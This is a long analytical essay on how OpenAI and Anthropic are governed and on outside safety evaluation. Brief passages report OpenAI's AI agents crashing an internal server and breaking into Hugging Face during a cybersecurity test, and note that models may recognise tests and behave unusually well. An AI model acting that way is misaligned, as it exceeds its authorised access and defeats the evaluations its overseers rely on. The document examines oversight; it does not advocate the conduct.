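OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and put it under the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duty to the mission, even when that cost investors money, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their original stake, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

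Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. The cap would limit investors' wealth if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but it did little about everyday financial pressure. If the $10 million stake had grown to $100 million and a successful launch would double it, the investor would still receive the whole gain. Restraint in ordinary decisions, such as whether to test a model for another month, depended on the directors, who could act only if they knew there was a decision to make.

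### The GPT-4 trial in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared files for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran a separate check on the finished product.

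In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them and without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports this, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

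It is unclear whether Altman knew about the test. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff. Either Altman knew and kept a serious breach from the people who were supposed to supervise him, or OpenAI's main partner bypassed him as well as the safety board.

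Microsoft's public statements made the breach harder to discover. In February 2023, after the Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered it months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". It also denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, and did not confirm that they had until after the New Yorker article appeared. In its statement for the summit, Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the joint review, which may be true of the later, wider launch.

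Waiting for the joint board would have been more careful. None of these accounts gives Microsoft's reason for not waiting, so the trial is weak evidence about commercial pressure. It is better evidence that neither a review board nor a board of directors can control a test it has not been told about.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a second problem with the reviews in sworn testimony. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing company. Her testimony apparently concerns the GPT-4 Turbo episode that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included in a memo about Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had relied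 on Murati's account and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever wrote the memo in the autumn of 2023 at the request of OpenAI's independent directors, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. The 52-page memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Sutskever confirmed at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

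On Friday 17 November these four directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that board members then heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group and to take any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman.

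An employee with $2m in shares risked little by signing. If the board gave in, the shares would keep their value, and if it didn't, the employee could take a job at Microsoft. Each signature made refusing less attractive, because few people would want to be among the last 70 in an organisation built for 770. But money cannot have been everyone's reason. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity and had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Many of his colleagues presumably thought Altman was a good chief executive whom the board had treated unfairly, and the directors had told them almost nothing that might change their minds.

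Microsoft was unusually well placed to make its offer because OpenAI already developed its models on Microsoft's computers. The directors could stop Altman from running OpenAI, but he could still do similar research with the same people and machines at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say.

Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that moment. Toner had a good point in principle, since a duty to humanity does not include a duty to keep a particular company alive. But the directors also had to consider what would replace it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they valued a working OpenAI under someone they trusted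 at 100, Altman's return with some concessions at 40, and an empty OpenAI at 0. They should then have held firm only if they saw more than a 40% chance that the staff would stay. Holding firm was hard to justify after nine in ten had signed the letter.

Altman returned after five days. Fortune (2025) attributes his return to "a mass employee revolt" and his brief move to Microsoft. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The old board won some concessions, including Altman's return without a board seat and his acceptance of an independent investigation.

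### Two explanations for the dismissal

Toner gave examples in a 2024 interview, six months too late to influence the staff. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley testified in 2026 that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, and that there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm.

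WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal, reached a different conclusion in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, which is all the company published, the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

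These explanations overlap, because a director who cannot trust what the chief executive says about safety reviews has also lost the main way of judging whether the products are safe. The criticism of the board's haste seems fair, since Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. A slower inquiry could have produced publishable evidence, but it would also have given Altman more time to organise his defence.

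In a 2024 essay for The Economist, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the profit motive, and called for regulation. A Scientific American commentary, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, went further, describing the new board as "entirely subordinate to Altman" and Altman as subordinate to the investors who had restored him.

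### The restructuring of October 2025

Altman defended the move away from the old structure in court, saying that only a for-profit could raise the money needed for safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, agreed not to object in return for conditions.

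| | 2019 design | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board runs it directly | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The nonprofit's board decides | The company's board decides |
| Directors' duty on safety | The mission comes first | Only the mission counts |
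| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's board can do it | The nonprofit's safety committee can do it |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, "or any other interest", when deciding safety and security questions. It places the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit and provides for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require extra precautions or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

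This last power covers cases like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had good test results but worried some testers. Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, told the Associated Press that its work extends well beyond existential risks. According to Fortune (2025), the committee could, for example, stop a chatbot that damages people's mental health. But it could act in time only if it heard about the testers' doubts before the launch.

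The overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit's power to replace the company's directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the boards were identical except for Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's. By September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and nine of them could remove the company's directors only by removing themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that monitor the agreements, counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer.

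The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Less than two months before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director, and the two directors it had added in July served on both boards.

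The Foundation's wealth could also influence its judgement. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that if all of this money was raised by issuing new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. A safety decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation $9.5 billion. By comparison, it planned to spend at least $1 billion in the following year. Someone could argue that the lost money would have served the mission. On a plain reading, the California agreement prevents the company's directors from using this argument on safety questions, because the Foundation is a stockholder too.

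Critics disagreed about how much the conditions had preserved. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman's dismissal was arguably a failed attempt to do so. The campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal.

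Musk's lawsuit did not undo the restructuring. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

### What the committee has done

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. It is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are employees.

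The best evidence that the committee has changed decisions is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that in many other cases its requests for information had held up a release, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and counts it as a sign of progress, although OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee used its power or why.

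Without those details, it is difficult to judge how independent the committee is. A two-month delay because of a dangerous capability, especially with a competitor about to launch, would be much stronger evidence of independence than a three-day delay because a report arrived late. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would significantly hurt the business.

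Kolter's testimony came before the major decisions of 2026. No public record shows that the committee ordered the August pause or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It may have advised on both, but OpenAI presented them as the company's own decisions. OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

That incident raises doubts about what the committee is told. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's cybersecurity tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. A veto over releases would not have helped, because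 OpenAI was not releasing anything. The committee's authority also covers how the company develops models, but it could have used that authority only if it had known in June what the responders knew.

Its members are part-time, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, so it has a reason to look for failures, and some of this support may exist even though OpenAI hasn't announced it. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the committee's contract and a list of the releases the committee delayed. Both would fit in the annual report on its mission that the California agreement requires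 the company to publish.

### When staff, money and computers can go elsewhere

WilmerHale agreed that the original board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned the decision. The directors reversed it themselves because they did not control most of what made OpenAI valuable. Staff could resign, Microsoft owned the computers, and investors could decline to put in more money.

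The committee's power to delay a release may be more useful than the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. A two-week delay would cost employees almost nothing, and hardly any would move to Microsoft over it. But if the committee halted OpenAI's main model for a year while Anthropic and Google continued to release theirs, the delay would threaten the value of everyone's shares, and the staff might react as they did in 2023. The committee's power is therefore most reliable when a delay costs little, and nobody knows whether the committee could enforce an expensive one.

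Staff can also threaten to leave to demand more caution. Several safety leaders left before the August pause, which may have been one reason for it. Because the ability to leave gives power to the majority view among staff, a board that wants to restrain the company has to persuade most of them, and the directors in 2023 barely tried to do so.

A stock-market listing would change these pressures. Not For Private Gain cites a report that OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. If shareholders who disliked a safety decision then sold their shares, the company would keep the money it had raised. But staff could also sell their shares on the open market and would have less reason to stay. Every delay would also visibly affect the share price, although directors could answer shareholders' complaints by citing the rule that only the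 mission counts.

The nonprofit appoints the company's directors through a class of shares called Class N. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up these shares, and it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to weaken the rights they carry. The agreement gives the attorney general no veto over such a change, so a state that wanted to stop it would probably have three weeks to go to court.

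## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the company's directors. The company created it in 2023 so that someone other than investors could weigh the public's interests, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At OpenAI, by contrast, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

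Anthropic went public in November 2026, announcing on the 20th that it had completed the sale of shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who gets to say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. Much of the answer is in the documents for the sale.

### Five kinds of share

In most companies, a share carries both a vote and a claim on the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes a share structure that separates the two.

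| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most directors |
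| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Trust elects the other four (Future Shock, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that they could give away 98% of their shares and still control that vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders lose the 50.1% after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at the company.

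The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

### What the directors must balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law does not rank the three. If a launch would earn $2 billion but carried a serious risk to strangers, the directors could lawfully launch or wait, provided they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

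The law therefore permits caution much more clearly than it requires it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and at a listed company of this size they must together hold at least $2m of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A non-stockholder harmed by one of Anthropic's models could sue over the injury but not to enforce that requirement.

OpenAI's agreement with California is formally stricter because it bars directors from considering investors' interests when they decide safety questions. Anthropic's directors must consider those interests but can choose how much weight to give them, so it matters a great deal who the directors are and who can replace them.

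### Trustees against management over a release

If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model on Friday and the trustees thought it needed another month of expert testing, the trustees could not order a delay. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They could advise the company's leaders and talk to the directors, but management's decision would stand unless the board stepped in.

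Four directors could outvote the other three and stop the launch. But the directors elected by the Trust don't have to follow its instructions, and they might side with management after hearing both arguments. The trustees could then replace them with stricter people, but finding a director takes months, while releasing a model takes an afternoon. This power is therefore more useful for influencing later releases.

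A vacant board seat weakens the Trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board in October as having three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by stockholders and one vacant Trust seat. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so if the six directors had split evenly over a launch, Dario Amodei would have decided whether it went ahead.

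That charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The examples loops gives do not include an ordinary release to customers. Trustees who learned of a dispute only after a launch would be in the same position as OpenAI's directors after the GPT-4 trial in India.

### Investors against the trustees

If the board held a model back for six months, the share price fell by 30% and every public shareholder voted for new directors, the founders could still outvote them with their 50.1%. Even with the founders' support, public shareholders could replace only the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. The prospectus warns that people who buy Class A shares will usually have no influence on the result of a vote. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, have no general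 vote.

The trustees would therefore win this dispute easily, even if the founders left. Once the founders' special share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Unhappy shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board each year, and the Trust would still elect most of the directors.

Investors have more influence through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Other suppliers release money when Anthropic takes delivery of their chips. Future Shock points out that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

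Anthropic's bills also put pressure on the company. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, or $194 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $183 million a day. Anthropic would still have to pay for computing if it paused a training run. But Mowshowitz also calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the sale, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Together these would cover the year's commitments three and a half times. Anthropic could afford to delay a model for some months, but a halt of several years would be harder to afford because its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

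The founders would also lose money if the share price fell, while the trustees would lose nothing. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price, so a 30% fall would cost each about $6 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their incentive to protect the share price.

Investors who wanted to overrule the Trust would do better to change its rules. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's reading of an earlier charter, found that amending the provisions on the Trust required at least 75% of the board to agree. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. However, a separate trust agreement governs the Trust too, and loops presumes that this agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Four days before Anthropic filed the prospectus,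 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

The prospectus allows for the possibility that the Trust's share will one day cease to exist, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but investors might then have a say in choosing the directors.

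### Founders and employees against the Trust

The Trust does not fully control one of the four board seats that make up its majority. This seat is "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) ("Anthropic about to list"), which relays a TechCrunch article. If the Trust nominates someone for it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees.

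Four is the smallest majority of seven, so this one seat can decide a board vote. Suppose the trustees want to replace all four of their directors with people who will stop a launch. They install three, but the committee refuses the fourth change and employees vote to keep the existing director, who sides with the three directors elected by the general vote. The Trust then loses four to three. It would have won by the same margin if the employees had supported it.

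Founders and employees acting together can therefore probably defeat the Trust, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. They cannot remove the other three Trust directors, so they could block a hostile majority but not create a board without Trust appointees. It is less clear what happens if employees reject a nominee for an empty seat. The Trust would presumably have to suggest someone else, and the board might be evenly split until it did.

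Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the Trust's choices. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board.

There is a reasonable case for some check of this kind. No outsider can vote the trustees out. Without a check, the company would have few ways to protect itself if they became careless or came under the influence of a government or a rival. Employees also know the models better than the trustees do. But many employees own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 most of the staff backed the chief executive against the board. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal vote.

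### Appointments and delays

The original plan let the Trust elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years and kept this promise about a year early. The Trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026, and in April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

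That majority lasted less than two months. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in late October. The Trust's directors therefore held only half the filled seats during the summer, when OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic said its own models did not require a pause. The trustees had the power to fill the seat but did not do so for at least five months, though there is no sign that a seventh director would have changed Anthropic's decision.

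The Trust has also been short of trustees. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That filled four of the five places, with the other two held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose knowledge of law and international affairs Anthropic had praised when he joined, was no longer a trustee.

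The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, yet none of these four is best known for it. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees mostly have to judge people, so this may matter less than it seems. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, so his experience is closer to approving a dangerous product than most directors' is. In October, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who seems to be another Trust appointee.

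No publicly known safety decision at Anthropic can be traced to the Trust. By contrast, the chairman of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. Trustees may well have persuaded Anthropic's managers in private, and managers may drop a plan because they expect the Trust to object. Anthropic could publish a list of when the Trust gave advice and how the company responded, even if some details had to stay secret.

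Critics mostly want to see the Trust's rules. Loops argues that a company whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public know who controls it, and asks Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the Trust's choice of directors. Anthropic argues that independent trustees, who gain nothing from a launch, can take a longer view than shareholders, and that the co-founders, whom the prospectus calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", protect the company from a takeover. This is a good argument against control by investors, but it leaves open how the trustees would restrain the founders.

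### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels and attached safeguards to each. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them before it could apply the required safeguards. For example, if it had a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon and could not yet protect that model from theft, it would have to stop. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe.

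In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy around specific capability thresholds, each with its own required safeguards. It kept the possibility of a pause but added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. Anthropic separated the precautions it would take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. It promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic said it might still delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the danger of a catastrophe was significant, but its own leaders would judge whether both conditions were met.

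Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not produced the common rules it had hoped for. These are serious arguments. In the racing models from the first section, one company's restraint does little if its rivals carry on, and a safety-minded company that falls behind loses its influence over everyone else.

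Still, rivals and imprecise tests already existed in 2023. The promise had become harder to keep since then, having required almost no sacrifice while no model came near the higher levels. OpenAI's brief pause in August 2026 also weakens the claim that a company cannot stop alone without falling behind, because OpenAI remained one of the leaders. A long pause could still have the effect Anthropic fears.

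The policy in force before the revision required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. Directors elected by the Trust were not yet a majority in February, so the Trust might have been unable to block the change, though it may have agreed with it. This was the most important known safety question on which the company had to consult the trustees, and the public does not know what they advised.

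Anthropic kept to its new position when it sold shares. According to Mowshowitz, the company commits in its prospectus to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to the lab, but treats slowing down as something the industry has to do together. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which would make that work the hardest for it to pause.

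### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

Companies include risk factors in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot later complain that they were not warned. Lawyers therefore list almost anything that might go wrong, so a warning that safety could reduce revenue is weak evidence that it does. But a company selling shares also has a reason to play down such costs, because it wants to look like a good investment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did this, mentioning existential risk only briefly in its filing and understating both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

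The political consequences are easier to see outside the prospectus. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), a summary of the filing, names the president in its headline. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to remove its limits on military uses of its models or lose a $200m contract. The company refused, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the label could cost more by discouraging other firms that work with the military. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose money and political favour over how customers use its models, which is good evidence of principle, but the dispute was not about paying for slower testing or giving up a launch date.

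Evidence that safety attracts customers is thinner. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, so its politics had not ruined its business. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and blames dislike of several Claude Opus models, the way Fable retains customers' data, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, many customers were comparing how well the models worked and how the companies handled their data. They would notice a model that deleted their files, and might pay more for one that didn't, but would be much less likely to notice whether the developer had kept a promise to pause.

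Whatever their purpose, the warnings may help protect Anthropic's directors from lawsuits. A shareholder who sues because the board delayed a profitable model will have bought the shares after receiving a prospectus that describes a duty to balance profit against the public benefit. The more plainly Anthropic warns investors that safety may cost them money, the more protection its directors will have if they decide to accept that cost.

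## Outside evaluators and employee whistleblowers

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees can act only on what they know, and most of that comes from the companies' managers. Outside evaluators and employees can give them and the public a second account. But a lab decides which evaluators get access, and it can dismiss an employee who shares too much with outsiders.

### Testing by invitation

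Before 2026, most outside evaluators tested models remotely, through the same kind of connection as paying customers. They often received only the final version, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so even a perfect test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

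OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and generally needed OpenAI's written approval before they published. The extracts treat the assessors' own work, the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI offered every assessor payment or free use of its models, which some declined, and says that payment never depended on the results. It did let METR, Apollo Research and others publish, but an assessor would have needed its permission to publish embarrassing findings about an unreleased model.

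Anthropic gave METR more access for a review in October 2025, including unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Customers had been using the model for three months by then, so the criticism could influence only later reports and models.

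According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an outside evaluator first worked inside a lab in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

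### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic continuously, and Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic acted first, giving this access to a METR team, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

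On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, each studying a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. That is two person-years, compared with three person-weeks in METR's first pilot at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

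Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will work mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
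| Access | Internal tools, private documents and a desk in the office | Selected models, records and staff; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Scope | Risk assessments, beginning with how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Funding | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
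| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Publication delay | METR published its October assessment on 5 November | OpenAI sees reports first and expects time to fix problems |
| Disputes | METR can tell the public that Anthropic has used its right to redact | Transluce can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee |
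| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic | OpenAI vets Transluce's staff; its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody had forced it to. He accepts that the scheme may meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But he says the scheme does not meet Altman's promise.

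### Whom the assessors may talk to

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

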